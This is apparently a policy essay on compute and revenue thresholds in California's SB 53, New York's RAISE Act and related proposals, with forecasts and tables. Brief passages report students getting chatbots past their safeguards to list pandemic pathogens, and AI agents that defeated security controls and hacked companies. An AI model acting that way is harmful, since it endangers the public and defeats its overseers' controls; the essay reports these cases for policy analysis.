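New York will soon have better information than any outside estimate, because large frontier developers must register with its new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust (DIGIT) by 1 January 2027, when the 2026 RAISE text takes effect. DIGIT, which is part of the Department of Financial Services, opened an online portal on 10 November 2026, as Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) describes.

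Gov. Hochul announced the first full-time hire at New York's AI oversight office only in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). At the same time, the state said it would begin directing large developers to register in November (*New York plans November registration push for large AI developers*, 2026). On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James created an AI unit to enforce the RAISE Act (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

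New York did not publish a list of companies when it opened the portal. According to Bot Mutiny, neither the law nor the state's announcement names a covered company or product. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) names OpenAI and Anthropic as companies that must register. That fits the estimates, but it is a news outlet's description and does not show that either company has filed.

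A list of registrants, if New York released one, would be the best evidence yet of which companies are covered. By registering, a company in effect declares that it has trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and that its group's revenue exceeds $500 million. But the list would omit frontier developers that don't meet the revenue test, such as a laboratory funded mainly by investors, and it might not show which of a company's models had crossed the compute threshold. A cautious company might also register without being sure that it had to.

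A fast-growing developer may become a large frontier developer in both states on 1 January 2027, when New York's law takes effect, because its status from that date depends on its 2026 revenue.

Developers will also have to check whether they fall under Illinois's SB 315, which starts in 2027 according to Chip Dispatch. The California and New York definitions do not determine a company's status in Illinois.

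### Forecasts and the count so far

Two forecasts from spring 2025 predicted how many models would pass 10^26 operations. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) started with the world's total AI compute and assumed it would grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assumed that 40% of it would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% after that. They then divided this share between large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, when models closest in size to the largest one used most of the compute. To account for uncertainty, they ran the calculation 1,000 times with different assumptions, including varying the largest run's share of the year's training compute from 5% to 50%.

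Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected the size of the largest training run from investment, chip prices and the length of runs, then used the historical pattern to estimate how far below it other models would fall. In its central scenario, the largest run grows by a factor of 4.6 each year.

| Models above 10^26 by | Kumar and Manning: median (90% range) | Epoch AI: central scenario (low and high scenarios) |
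| --- | --- | --- |
| End of 2025 | 7 (3 to 11) | About 10 |
| End of 2026 | 24 (12 to 38) | About 30 (10 and 80) |
| End of 2027 | 47 (27 to 81) | |
| End of 2028 | 81 (45 to 148) | |
| End of 2029 | | 235 (61 and 528) |

The public count for 2025 is two to four models, which is at the bottom of these ranges and below the medians of seven and ten. Grok 3 and Grok 4 exceeded the threshold, GPT-4.5 very probably did, and Claude Opus 4 may have. The true number could be higher, because Epoch AI could not estimate the training compute of Google's models or OpenAI's reasoning models.

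Growth in the size of the largest training runs also seems to have slowed. Epoch AI had projected that the top models would pass 10^26 operations in 2024 if compute kept growing fourfold a year, and Grok 3 arrived only slightly late, in February 2025. But fivefold annual growth, the average Epoch AI reports since 2020, would have taken the largest run from Grok 3's 4.6 × 10^26 operations to about 2.3 × 10^27 by February 2026. In September 2026, the largest known run was still Grok 4's.

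Part of the explanation is that developers found cheaper ways to improve their models. They shifted effort to reinforcement learning and spent heavily on experiments to find better training methods. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said in a podcast quoted by Transformer that a laboratory wants to be sure it has the right algorithm before it commits to a huge run. The other part is probably secrecy. The chips available in 2026 could easily have supported runs above 10^27 operations, and outsiders would have no direct way to know whether any took place.

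The forecasts for the end of 2026 are hard to check. If the five large American laboratories in the table accounted for every model above the threshold, they would need to have completed between two and three runs each to reach the bottom of Kumar and Manning's range, and nearly eight each to reach the top. The lower figure is easy to believe, but reaching the higher one would probably require other developers to have crossed the threshold too.

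The forecasts also don't cover the same set of models as the laws. Epoch AI counts training runs and doesn't count later versions of a base model separately, so a base model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and its five updates would count as one model. Under the cumulative count, all six are frontier models, though not every update needs its own transparency report. But the forecasts include models from anywhere in the world, some of which may not be available in California or New York.

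Kumar and Manning also forecast how many models would exceed a moving threshold, set at a tenth of the largest training run to date. Their median forecast was a steady 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, while the number above a fixed 10^26 operations kept rising. With Grok 4 as the largest known run, the moving threshold would now be about 5 × 10^25 operations, which would include Llama 4 Behemoth. If a laboratory has secretly trained a model with 3 × 10^27 operations, the threshold should be 3 × 10^26, and even GPT-4.5 might fall below it.

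## The SB 1047 veto and the case for and against thresholds based on size

Many of the best recent models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, so a law with its threshold at that number does not cover them. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he similarly argued that a law based on size could miss dangerous models. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same 10^26 threshold.

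### Newsom's argument

In the veto message, Newsom wrote that a key question was whether regulation should depend on the cost and number of computations needed to develop a model, or on the system's actual risks. He gave three reasons for preferring actual risks:

1. SB 1047 applied only to the largest and most expensive models.
2. Smaller, specialized models may turn out to be just as dangerous, or more so.
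3. The bill ignored where a model was used. It did not consider whether a system worked in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and it applied strict standards to a large system's most basic functions.

Newsom concluded that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" and might hold back useful innovation. He also objected that it was not based on evidence about how AI was developing, and said any framework had to keep pace with the technology. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

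The first reason is correct about which models the bill covered, but Newsom overstated the contrast between size and actual risk, because what developers could do with a covered model depended on its risk. Suppose two models each took 2 × 10^26 operations and cost $281 million to train. One gives no meaningful help with weapons, and the other could guide a novice through making a deadly virus. SB 1047 would have required the developer to assess both, and would have allowed it to release the first but not the second.

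In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener said Newsom's veto message criticized the bill because it "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". The two complaints are compatible, because a test based on risk could add dangerous small models and leave out harmless large ones. Wiener also called it "patently absurd" to suggest that the bill had no basis in empirical evidence, since leading AI researchers had helped to write it. Their involvement is a reason to take the bill seriously, but it does not show that 10^26 was the right threshold.

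The reply did not directly address small models, but Wiener had excluded them deliberately. In July 2024 he had argued that models below the threshold could not, on current evidence, cause critical harm. He had also said, at the town hall Transformer reported on, that he did not want to cover people creating smaller models.

### Dangerous models below the threshold

Some supporters of the bill did not believe that Newsom's concern about small models was sincere. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that the governor had warned about the bill's "chilling effect" only weeks earlier, and thought Newsom would have been even more likely to veto a broader bill. Mowshowitz quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who agreed and added that there are good reasons to treat the most expensive models differently, such as keeping it easy for startups to enter the market. Another commentator,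 Michael Cohen, suggested starting with large models and extending the law later.

Newsom's motives do not settle whether he was right about small models. The stronger objection is that if small models are also dangerous, the legislature has a reason to cover more models, but not to leave the large ones unregulated. The worry about false security could justify a veto only if the law would make people less careful, and his veto message offered no evidence that it would.

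There was already some evidence that models trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations could be dangerous. In its September analysis of SB 53, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers changed an AI system for designing drugs so that it rewarded toxicity instead of penalizing it. Within six hours, the system had proposed 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents, including new molecules that might be deadlier than known ones.

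The committee cites this experiment when listing the risks of frontier models, but the experiment better supports Newsom's point. The system was specialized, and even two years later no publicly released model had used 10^26 operations. Its main limitation as evidence of danger is that it produced only designs, so an attacker would still have to make, store and spread the chemical.

The committee's biology example is a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which students got around the safeguards of several general-purpose chatbots. Within an hour, they had identified four pathogens that could cause a pandemic. The chatbots also explained how to produce the pathogens and which DNA suppliers might not screen orders. The researchers published this work in 2023, when the best-known large model was GPT-4, trained with an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 operations. The exercise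 did not test whether a novice could carry out the laboratory work, so it is better evidence of easier access to information than of an ability to cause harm.

### Regulating uses

A law could instead set rules for particular uses of AI. A news report that Mowshowitz quotes illustrated the governor's point by noting that smaller models sometimes handle electrical grids or medical records, while large ones may only do customer service. For harms such as a wrong diagnosis or an unfair loan denial, the use matters more than the model's size. A hospital or bank can check its system's decisions in ways the developer cannot.

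SB 1047 mainly addressed other harms, such as biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure. Someone planning such an attack will not follow rules on how to use a model. Mowshowitz argues that people can use a capable general-purpose model for almost anything, and that a developer loses control of an open-weight model entirely once it publishes the parameters. Before release, the developer can still test the model, add safeguards or keep it private.

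Mowshowitz also rejects the claim about basic functions, because SB 1047 restricted the release of unsafe models and did not restrict their functions. He is mostly right, since a company that used a covered model to answer customers' questions would have had no extra duty for doing so. But he goes too far in saying that a developer would be "in the clear" after release, because the bill also required yearly audits and reports of safety incidents.

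Rules on how AI is used could affect far more businesses than a threshold of 10^26 operations. The policy analyst Dean Ball, whom Mowshowitz quotes, gave the example of California's government contractors, who must document every use of generative AI. A similar rule for private companies would cover many thousands of employers, while SB 1047 would have covered perhaps a few dozen developers at most.

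The two approaches can also work together. Newsom wrote that he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the preceding 30 days, so California was already regulating some uses when he rejected SB 1047. His point about use, though a good argument for those bills, is a weak reason to reject a separate law on catastrophic harm.

### Four kinds of threshold

The working group that Newsom appointed after the veto published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) in June 2025. The report does not support or oppose any particular bill. It defines a threshold as a rule that compares some quantity with a fixed value and applies more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. It says every threshold is imperfect because most risks increase gradually and lawmakers have to use measurable substitutes for what they care about.

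The table sets out the four kinds of threshold the group considered.

| Kind | Example | Merits | Faults |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | Number of employees or revenue | Can spare small companies that lack staff to comply | Misses small but influential developers, and includes large companies that are only trying out AI |
| Cost | Training compute or its price | A developer can estimate it before training | Says little about how people will use the model, and goes out of date as methods improve |
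| Model | Scores on a test of finding software vulnerabilities | Measures a dangerous ability directly, and outsiders may be able to repeat the test | Available only after training, and experts disagree about which tests to trust |
| Impact | Number of commercial users | Shows how many people depend on the model | Available only after release, and developers of open models may not know it |

The group recommends starting from the purpose of a law. A legislature could exempt companies with few employees or little revenue if it wants to help startups. It could look at tests of dangerous abilities if it wants to prevent misuse, and at the number and kind of users if it wants to prevent widespread disruption.

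A legislature choosing a measure should also ask when a developer will know the number, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it. Outside checks matter because companies may not volunteer that a law applies to them. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier New York AI rule under which companies decided for themselves whether they were covered, and few complied. Under SB 53, developers also make the first decision about whether they are covered, but outsiders can at least estimate the size of a training run from chips and data centers.

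On compute, the group lists three strengths. Fairly authoritative methods exist for measuring it, developers can estimate it in advance, and companies that run data centers may be able to verify it. It also lists several weaknesses:

- Models for text, images and other kinds of data use very different amounts of compute.
- Better algorithms can make a threshold outdated quickly.
- Compute is a poor predictor of risk, because it does not reflect how a model is distributed or used.
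- Developers are shifting computation from training to use.
- Distillation and synthetic data make the total hard to calculate.

The group concludes that compute should not be the only test. If a law uses compute at all, it may work best as an easy first filter to find developers that deserve a closer look. The group received more than 60 responses to its draft. Those that discussed compute thresholds disagreed about whether to keep them, but all accepted that the thresholds have serious flaws.

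Bommasani and colleagues point to the EU's AI Act as a more flexible design. The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, but it lets the regulator consider other evidence, including test results, the size of the data set and the number of users. A scientific panel can warn the regulator about a dangerous model below the threshold. SB 53 and the 2026 RAISE text give no one the power to designate such a model.

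### How SB 53 changed in 2025

Wiener's 2025 bill went through several definitions in two months. The 8 July version applied to a "large developer", meaning anyone who had trained, or begun to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 operations. It had no revenue test.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), in its July analysis, noted the working group's warning about relying on compute alone. In response, Wiener agreed to also require annual revenue above $100 million. Anthropic had recently mentioned the same amount in its proposal for a transparency law.

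The revenue test was an odd way to follow the group's advice. A first filter is supposed to find developers for closer examination, but a revenue test excludes some of them without anyone examining their models. It also resembles the general tests of company size that Bommasani and colleagues cautioned against. However, the committee's aim was to protect startups, and the group had said that revenue could suit that purpose.

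| Version | Who had the main duties | Which of their models the duties covered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 July | Developers of at least one foundation model above 10^26 operations | Foundation models of any size |
| After the July committee amendments | The same, if they had more than $100 million in yearly revenue | Foundation models of any size |
| 2 September | The same, if they had more than $500 million in yearly revenue | Foundation models of any size |
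| 5 September, later enacted | Large frontier developers, with lighter duties for smaller frontier developers | Only foundation models above 10^26 operations, with later training included in the count |

The change in the last column may matter more than the revenue figure, which attracted most of the attention. The July draft already included the definition of a foundation model that is now law. In that draft, a developer with one model above 10^26 operations had duties for its other foundation models too, although its safety protocol could explain why it left out those that posed no material catastrophic risk. The September amendments limited the duties to models above the threshold. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists this among the changes made to satisfy opponents.

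Suppose a laboratory with $3 billion in revenue has trained one model with 2 × 10^26 operations and then releases a separate reasoning model that took 5 × 10^25. Under the July draft, the laboratory would have had to publish a transparency report for the reasoning model and report any critical safety incident involving it. The enacted law imposes neither duty, even though the reasoning model could be the more capable of the two.

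The cumulative count could still bring the reasoning model in, but only if the laboratory used at least as much compute again on it.

The draft of 2 September imposed no duties on a company with less than $500 million in revenue, however large its models were. The enacted law restored some coverage by giving such a company the lighter duties of a frontier developer.

The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association that opposed SB 53, confused the bill with its predecessor, SB 1047. In a letter reproduced in a floor analysis by the California Legislature (2025), it objected to the bill's "$100,000,000 compute cost threshold". SB 1047 had such a threshold, but the $100 million in SB 53 was revenue, and it had risen to $500 million by the time of the analysis. The association's complaint that prices keep changing therefore did not apply. Its other objection, that a test of scale can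 include harmless models and miss dangerous small ones, applies equally to a threshold of 10^26 operations.

### SB 53 and the objections in the veto message

SB 53 most clearly addresses Newsom's complaint about evidence. The legislature had the working group's report, and the law will produce more information by requiring developers to publish what they do about risks and to report incidents.

SB 53 also relaxes the strict standards that Newsom disliked. A developer of a large model used for simple tasks must publish documents and report incidents, but the law does not require outside audits or forbid the model's release. SB 53 drops the cost condition as well.

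Otherwise, the law still bases its thresholds on size rather than risk. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and adds a second measure of size, the developer's revenue. Neither test depends on whether a model is used in a hospital, in controlling a power grid or in writing advertisements.

SB 53 is further than SB 1047 from what Newsom wanted on specialized models. SB 1047 could have covered a very large protein-design model, but SB 53 may not, because it applies only to general-purpose foundation models. Neither bill covers a small drug-design system like the one in the 2022 experiment.

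In the findings of *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the California Legislature acknowledged part of the problem. It warned that foundation models "developed by smaller companies or that are behind the frontier" could one day be dangerous enough to call for another law. This reduces the risk of false security, since the law states that some dangerous models may fall outside it. But the finding mentions only foundation models, not the specialized models Newsom had in mind.

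SB 53 is less adaptable than SB 1047 in one respect, because no agency can change its threshold. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) criticizes this.

Newsom signed a bill that left his main objection largely unanswered. One explanation is Mowshowitz's suspicion that size was never the real problem. Another is that a rough test is easier to accept when the consequences are mild. Wrongly including a harmless model under SB 1047 could have led to audits and potentially large penalties, whereas under SB 53 it mostly means paperwork. But this doesn't explain why Newsom would accept a test that leaves out dangerous models.

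### How well compute predicts capability

Researchers had argued for and against compute thresholds before the veto. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that training compute was the best available first filter for general-purpose models, because it correlates with capability and developers can measure it early. They did not think compute alone should determine which safety measures a developer must take. Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research laboratory, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing quickly, so fixed thresholds would probably fail to reduce risk.

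Evidence since then supports parts of both arguments. Epoch AI can estimate an ordinary language model's compute fairly well from its test scores, which would be impossible unless compute and capability were closely related. But the method does not suit reasoning models, which have become standard since 2024, so the relationship is weakest for them.

The working group's examples show how loosely capability now tracks training compute. Bommasani and colleagues define frontier models as the most capable foundation models and name eight noteworthy ones as of March 2025. The table compares their training compute with the 10^26 threshold, using Epoch AI's estimates and the standard formula.

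| Model | Training compute | Above 10^26 operations? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| xAI's Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Yes |
| OpenAI's o3 | Below 6.3 × 10^25 | Probably not |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Below 6.3 × 10^25 | Probably not |
| Meta's Llama 3.3 | About 6.3 × 10^24 | No |
| Alibaba's QwQ-32B | About 3.5 × 10^24 for its base model | Almost certainly not |
| DeepSeek's R1 | About 3.3 × 10^24 for its base model | Almost certainly not |
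| Google's Gemini 2.0 | No public estimate | Unknown |
| Tencent's Hunyuan-Turbo S | No public estimate | Unknown |

Only one of the eight is known to have exceeded the threshold. The Assembly committee's analysis of SB 53 similarly gives o3, Gemini 2.0, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1 as examples of modern frontier models, but no public estimate would make any of them a frontier model under the bill.

The most serious case is o3, which Bommasani and colleagues report outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote about o3 and a smaller model released with it, saying that its biology evaluations placed its models "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. A test score does not show that a novice could make a weapon with the model's help. Still, SB 53 lists this risk first in its definition of catastrophic risk, and o3 was probably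 below the law's threshold.

Small models remained useful in 2026, when Cursor built its commercial coding model on Kimi K2.5, which is far below the threshold.

Efficiency gains create a further problem for any fixed threshold. Suppose a dangerous ability requires 10^26 operations today, and each year the requirement falls to a third of what it was the year before. On rented H100s at $2 an hour, the compute for a model with that ability costs $140 million now, about $47 million after one year and $16 million after two. By then a developer needs only 1.1 × 10^25 operations, too few for SB 53 to apply.

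According to Bommasani and colleagues, the compute used to train leading models had been increasing about fourfold a year. At that rate, if the largest training run uses 10^26 operations, the largest run two years later will use 16 times as many. A legislature that wants to cover only the leading developers would therefore have to raise the threshold over time, while one that wants to cover every model with a given dangerous ability would have to lower it. SB 53's findings refer to both aims, which a single fixed threshold cannot meet for long.

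The training total also leaves out the computation a model uses to answer requests. A model with 400 billion active parameters needs about 8 × 10^15 operations to write a 10,000-token answer. A thousand attempts at the same problem take about 8 × 10^18 operations, less than a ten-millionth of the threshold, and cost about $45 on an H100 at 10% utilization. Extra attempts help most when the user can recognize a correct answer, as with software that either runs or fails.

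The cumulative count only partly answers this objection. A developer usually has to use reinforcement learning to teach a model to reason at length, and the operations used count toward the total. But this training took little compute for the first such models, as Epoch AI found with o1 and o3, so counting it would not have brought o3 near 10^26 operations.

These problems matter less if compute is a first filter rather than the only test. A filter works if it catches most of the models that need a closer look, even if it also catches some harmless ones. That suggests a fairly low threshold, especially for light duties. If California had used the EU's figure of 10^25 for the short transparency report, it would have covered models on the scale of GPT-4 with little burden on their developers. That threshold would still have missed R1 and QwQ-32B. The EU also lets its regulator consider other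 evidence because a compute threshold can miss models like these.

SB 53 does have a second stage for large frontier developers, whose frameworks must explain how they decide whether a frontier model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. But each developer writes its own test, and a model below 10^26 operations never reaches that stage.

### Regulating companies instead of models

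The most worrying test results in the working group's report came from models built by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three companies are probably large frontier developers, although some of those models were below the compute threshold. Compute is therefore a better way to identify the companies that build dangerous models than to identify the models themselves.

Dean Ball, the analyst who had warned about rules on uses, and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed a way to act on this difference. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025) suggests regulating the large companies that develop frontier AI instead of individual models. A law could identify these companies by their total spending on AI research and development, then require them to manage risks throughout the business, including in how they protect their models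 from theft and use new models internally.

Denain and Wu's estimate for OpenAI suggests that counting the operations in a single training run ignores most of a laboratory's research computing. A test of total spending includes that computing, and a company cannot avoid the test by replacing one large training run with several smaller ones or by shifting from pre-training to reinforcement learning.

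The working group's warning about developer thresholds applies less strongly to this proposal than to SB 53's revenue test. Bommasani and colleagues objected to general measures that do not distinguish a company's AI work from the rest of its business, and a measure of spending on AI research does. It would cover a laboratory with billions from investors and no revenue, but not a supermarket chain with $10 billion in sales and a small chatbot project.

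The table compares three approaches, assuming for illustration that an entity-based law would start at $1 billion a year in AI research spending.

| Case | SB 53 as enacted | SB 53 draft of 8 July 2025 | Entity-based law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large laboratory with an earlier frontier model releases a reasoning model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations | Developer covered, but not this model | Both covered | Covered |
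| Laboratory with little revenue spends $1.2 billion a year and trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations | Lighter duties only | Covered | Covered |
| Company that spends $200 million a year releases a reasoning model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, its largest so far | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| Small firm trains a specialized drug-design model | Outside | Outside | Outside |

The July draft was partly entity-based, because if a company had one very large model, the duties covered all its foundation models. Three months after Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed this approach, the legislature moved away from it by limiting the duties to models above the threshold. The enacted law keeps some elements of the approach, such as the protection for safety staff.

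An entity-based law would also lead to disputes over measurement. A company that uses the same chips for research and for serving customers would have to divide the cost between them, and it could classify some research as ordinary product development. An operation count is easier to define, although outsiders often cannot see it.

The last two rows of the table pose a greater difficulty. Newsom was concerned about small models, which a law aimed at the biggest spenders would also miss. Lowering the threshold to cover every firm that could train a drug-design model would impose duties on universities and small biotechnology companies throughout the state, most of whose models are harmless.

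A rule that does not depend on the model may work better for some of these risks. The researchers who ran the MIT exercise recommended strict screening of orders for synthetic DNA, along with independent tests of chatbots and the removal of dangerous material from training data. A supplier that screens orders can refuse to make a dangerous sequence whether the customer got the idea from a frontier model, a small one or a textbook.

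## California's review of its own definitions

SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to review the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the department must recommend to the Legislature whether and how to change them.

Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code sets a goal for each definition. "Frontier model" should apply to foundation models at the frontier of AI development, "frontier developer" to developers "who are themselves at the frontier", and "large frontier developer" to "well-resourced" frontier developers.

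The first goal could support moving the threshold in either direction. The threshold should rise as the largest training runs grow if "frontier" refers to their size, but it is already too high if "frontier" refers to capability, since several of the best models of 2025 probably took fewer than 10^26 operations. The department could also recommend criteria based on what models can do, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in September 2025.

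The second goal helps the department decide how to treat anyone who builds on another developer's model. A student who fine-tunes a large open model over a weekend is not at the frontier, so the department would have good grounds to recommend excluding such people, through Curl's proposed limit to substantial AI businesses or another rule.

The review does not cover the definition of "foundation model", so the department has no instruction to clarify what makes a data set "broad" or an output "general", although whether the law applies to a large biology model depends on those words.

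### Alignment with other thresholds

The department must weigh five considerations, including input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies, and the thresholds that international standards and federal rules use for managing catastrophic risk. If a federal law or regulation adopts a definition, the department must align its recommendation with that definition as far as SB 53's purposes allow.

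The department currently has little to align California's definition with. Executive Order 14110, which also used 10^26, is no longer in force. *What Are Frontier AI Models*, by the think tank Third Way, describes training compute as the most common legal test for frontier models, but the EU's threshold is 10^25, a tenth of California's. The department must consider the EU figure but need not adopt it. The lower threshold would also fit poorly with the goal of covering only the frontier, because GPT-4 exceeded it in 2023.

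Congress may eventually define a frontier model itself. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three federal proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so California's definitions would still matter if one passed.

If Congress set a threshold of 10^27 operations, a California law aligned with it would cover no model that outsiders can currently identify, because the largest publicly known training run, Grok 4's, used about half that many. The department could reasonably conclude that this would defeat SB 53's purposes. It would have a weaker case for rejecting a federal definition that kept the 10^26 threshold but counted only the original training run.

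The statute does not mention alignment with other states, although New York copied California's definitions partly for uniformity. If California changed its compute threshold, New York's would stay at 10^26 operations until New York acted too. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that developers will face a growing patchwork if more states write their own definitions, and suggests that all states follow the same national and international standards. It cites a Michigan bill with no compute threshold, which would instead cover developers that spent at least $100 million over the previous year and at least $5 million on one model.

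### Advance notice, simplicity and outside checks

The other three considerations are practical. The department must consider whether a developer can know its status before training or deployment, how complicated that status is to determine, and whether anyone else can verify it. The governor's working group had recommended similar criteria for judging thresholds. The table applies these tests to the main parts of SB 53's definitions.

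| Part of the definition | Can a developer know in advance? | Is it simple? | Can outsiders check it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^26 operations, applied to one planned run | Yes, from the planned parameters and tokens | Mostly | Roughly, from the chips and the length of the run |
| Cumulative count | Only if the developer has already planned its later training | No | Poorly |
| $500 million in revenue | Usually, except close to the limit | Mostly, apart from affiliates | Yes for listed companies, less so for private ones |

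The outcome of the revenue test can be uncertain when a project runs into a new year. If a company starts training in November 2026 and releases the model in February 2027, its 2026 revenue will count at release. A company that expects that revenue to be between $480 million and $520 million does not yet know whether it will have to publish a framework.

The cumulative count creates a much wider range of uncertainty. Suppose a developer expects later training to add between 10% and 60% to the operations of the original run. The total for any original run between about 6.3 × 10^25 and 9.1 × 10^25 operations could then fall on either side of the threshold. SB 53 reduces the problem by basing a developer's status during training on how much computing power it intends to use, but a decision to do more reinforcement learning can still change that status months later.

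Total training compute is hard to calculate because a developer has to keep records for every stage of training and decide how to count synthetic data, merged models and discarded training runs. The California Department of Technology could recommend rules for these cases without changing the 10^26 figure, which would make the definition longer but easier to apply.

Outsiders would find it even harder to check how much compute a model used. A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips running at 40% utilization performs about 1.2 × 10^27 operations in a year. Even an outsider who knew this total exactly could not tell whether a particular model had exceeded 10^26 operations, because that depends on whether the model received more than about 8% of the cluster's work. Pre-training is easier to detect because a run may occupy most of a cluster for weeks, whereas a developer can spread reinforcement learning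 over many months and mix it with experiments and customers' requests.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that the world cannot see what is going on inside AI laboratories. It proposes publishing how laboratories divide their compute, and Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal data. The percentages of compute alone would not show whether a model had passed 10^26 operations, but evaluators with access to training records could add them up.

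The statute calls for definitions that "parties other than the frontier developer" can verify. An outside evaluator working inside the company would qualify, but could check only a company that had already granted access. This would not expose a company that wrongly decided the law did not apply to it, which is the case where an outside check matters most.

### The conflict over the cumulative count

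Counting only the original training run does best on all three tests, but it would leave out later training, a growing part of how developers train their models. A model with an original run of 8 × 10^25 operations and 60% more in later training would fall outside such a rule with a total of 1.28 × 10^26, while a model with an original run of 1.01 × 10^26 and 10% more in later training would fall inside with a smaller total of 1.11 × 10^26.

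California could count only the original run but lower the threshold to 5 × 10^25. That would cover every model that now exceeds 10^26, as long as its later training used no more compute than the original run. It would also cover some much smaller models, such as one with an original run of 5.5 × 10^25 and a total of 6 × 10^25. But it would miss a model that followed Cursor's approach with Composer 2.5. An original run of 1.6 × 10^25, followed by 5.7 times as much further training, gives a total of 1.07 × 10^26.

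Alternatively, California could keep the cumulative count and let a developer rely on a reasonable written forecast until its actual total passed 10^26. It could also require developers to report the final total to the state. The forecast would give developers more certainty at the start, and the report would give regulators a figure to compare with outside estimates. Both would add paperwork and make the rule less simple. This still seems a better compromise than ignoring later training, because being hard to measure does not make reinforcement learning less important.

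The revenue test does well on all three practical criteria but does not reliably identify "well-resourced" developers, since it leaves out a laboratory with $3 billion from investors and little revenue.

### The 2026 review so far

The California Department of Technology collected input through an online form with a separate section for each definition, and said it would review only responses it received before 1 June 2026. Under its privacy notice, the department may publish every response with the submitter's name, but the review's web page does not show which organizations took part or what they proposed.

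In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their April 2025 comments on the group's draft, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) praised the group for recognizing that different AI policies need different criteria for whom they cover. The point also applies to this review, because SB 53 uses the same 10^26 threshold for a short transparency report and for incident reporting, and California may soon attach heavier duties to it.

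The department had not yet filed its report in August 2026, according to California's register of reports to the Legislature. The register's entry, *Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, gave a due date of 1 January 2027.

The responses predate the state's more ambitious plans because the cutoff for input was early. On 18 September, Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which cited AI agents that had defeated their developers' security controls and hacked other companies. He told the Government Operations Agency, the department's parent agency, to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws by 16 November. The order required recommendations on at least four subjects, only one of which concerned a definition. Newsom wanted the definition of "critical safety incidents" to cover more cases in which a developer loses control of a model.

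### The November 2026 recommendations

The state released the agency's recommendations on 18 November. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) says the state should set baseline safety standards, require independent testing throughout training and deployment, and have the power to order an emergency shutdown. It also proposes a power to limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The announcement lists no change to the 10^26 threshold, the cumulative count or the $500 million revenue test.

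The announcement describes the baseline standards as applying to "all AI developers". Read literally, that would include a two-person startup that trains a small model to sort photographs. Newsom probably did not mean to include such companies, since his September order proposed placing independent verifiers inside "large frontier developers". But the phrase leaves unclear whether the new standards would apply only to companies that SB 53 already covers.

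Reactions to the agency's full report suggest that it does address scope. The Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), a collection of supportive comments published the next day, quotes AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of frontier AI. AVERI agreed with the report that a company that invests significantly in AI research should count as a large frontier developer, whatever its revenue. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of SB 53's sponsors, also listed "fixing scoping in existing state laws" among the report's proposals.

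An investment test would cover the laboratory with $3 billion from investors. A company would know in advance whether it met the test, because it sets its research budget before it spends the money. The test would be more complicated than a revenue test, because the company would have to separate research from its other costs. It would also be harder for outsiders to check, because private companies need not publish their research spending and listed companies seldom separate AI from other research.

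AVERI's summary could describe either of two tests. Under the narrower test, research spending would replace only the revenue requirement, and a company would still need to have trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. Under the broader test, research spending alone would be enough, so the law could cover a company whose models all took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. This broader test would resemble the entity-based regulation that Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed.

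The Carnegie report *Trust but Verify*, published eight days before the announcement, also raises the question of which companies to cover, but its summary proposes no new threshold or revenue figure. Singer and colleagues call for better evaluation of models, fuller information about serious incidents and a response to recursive self-improvement. Their general approach is for companies to disclose what they do and for the government to verify it, which favors definitions the government can check.

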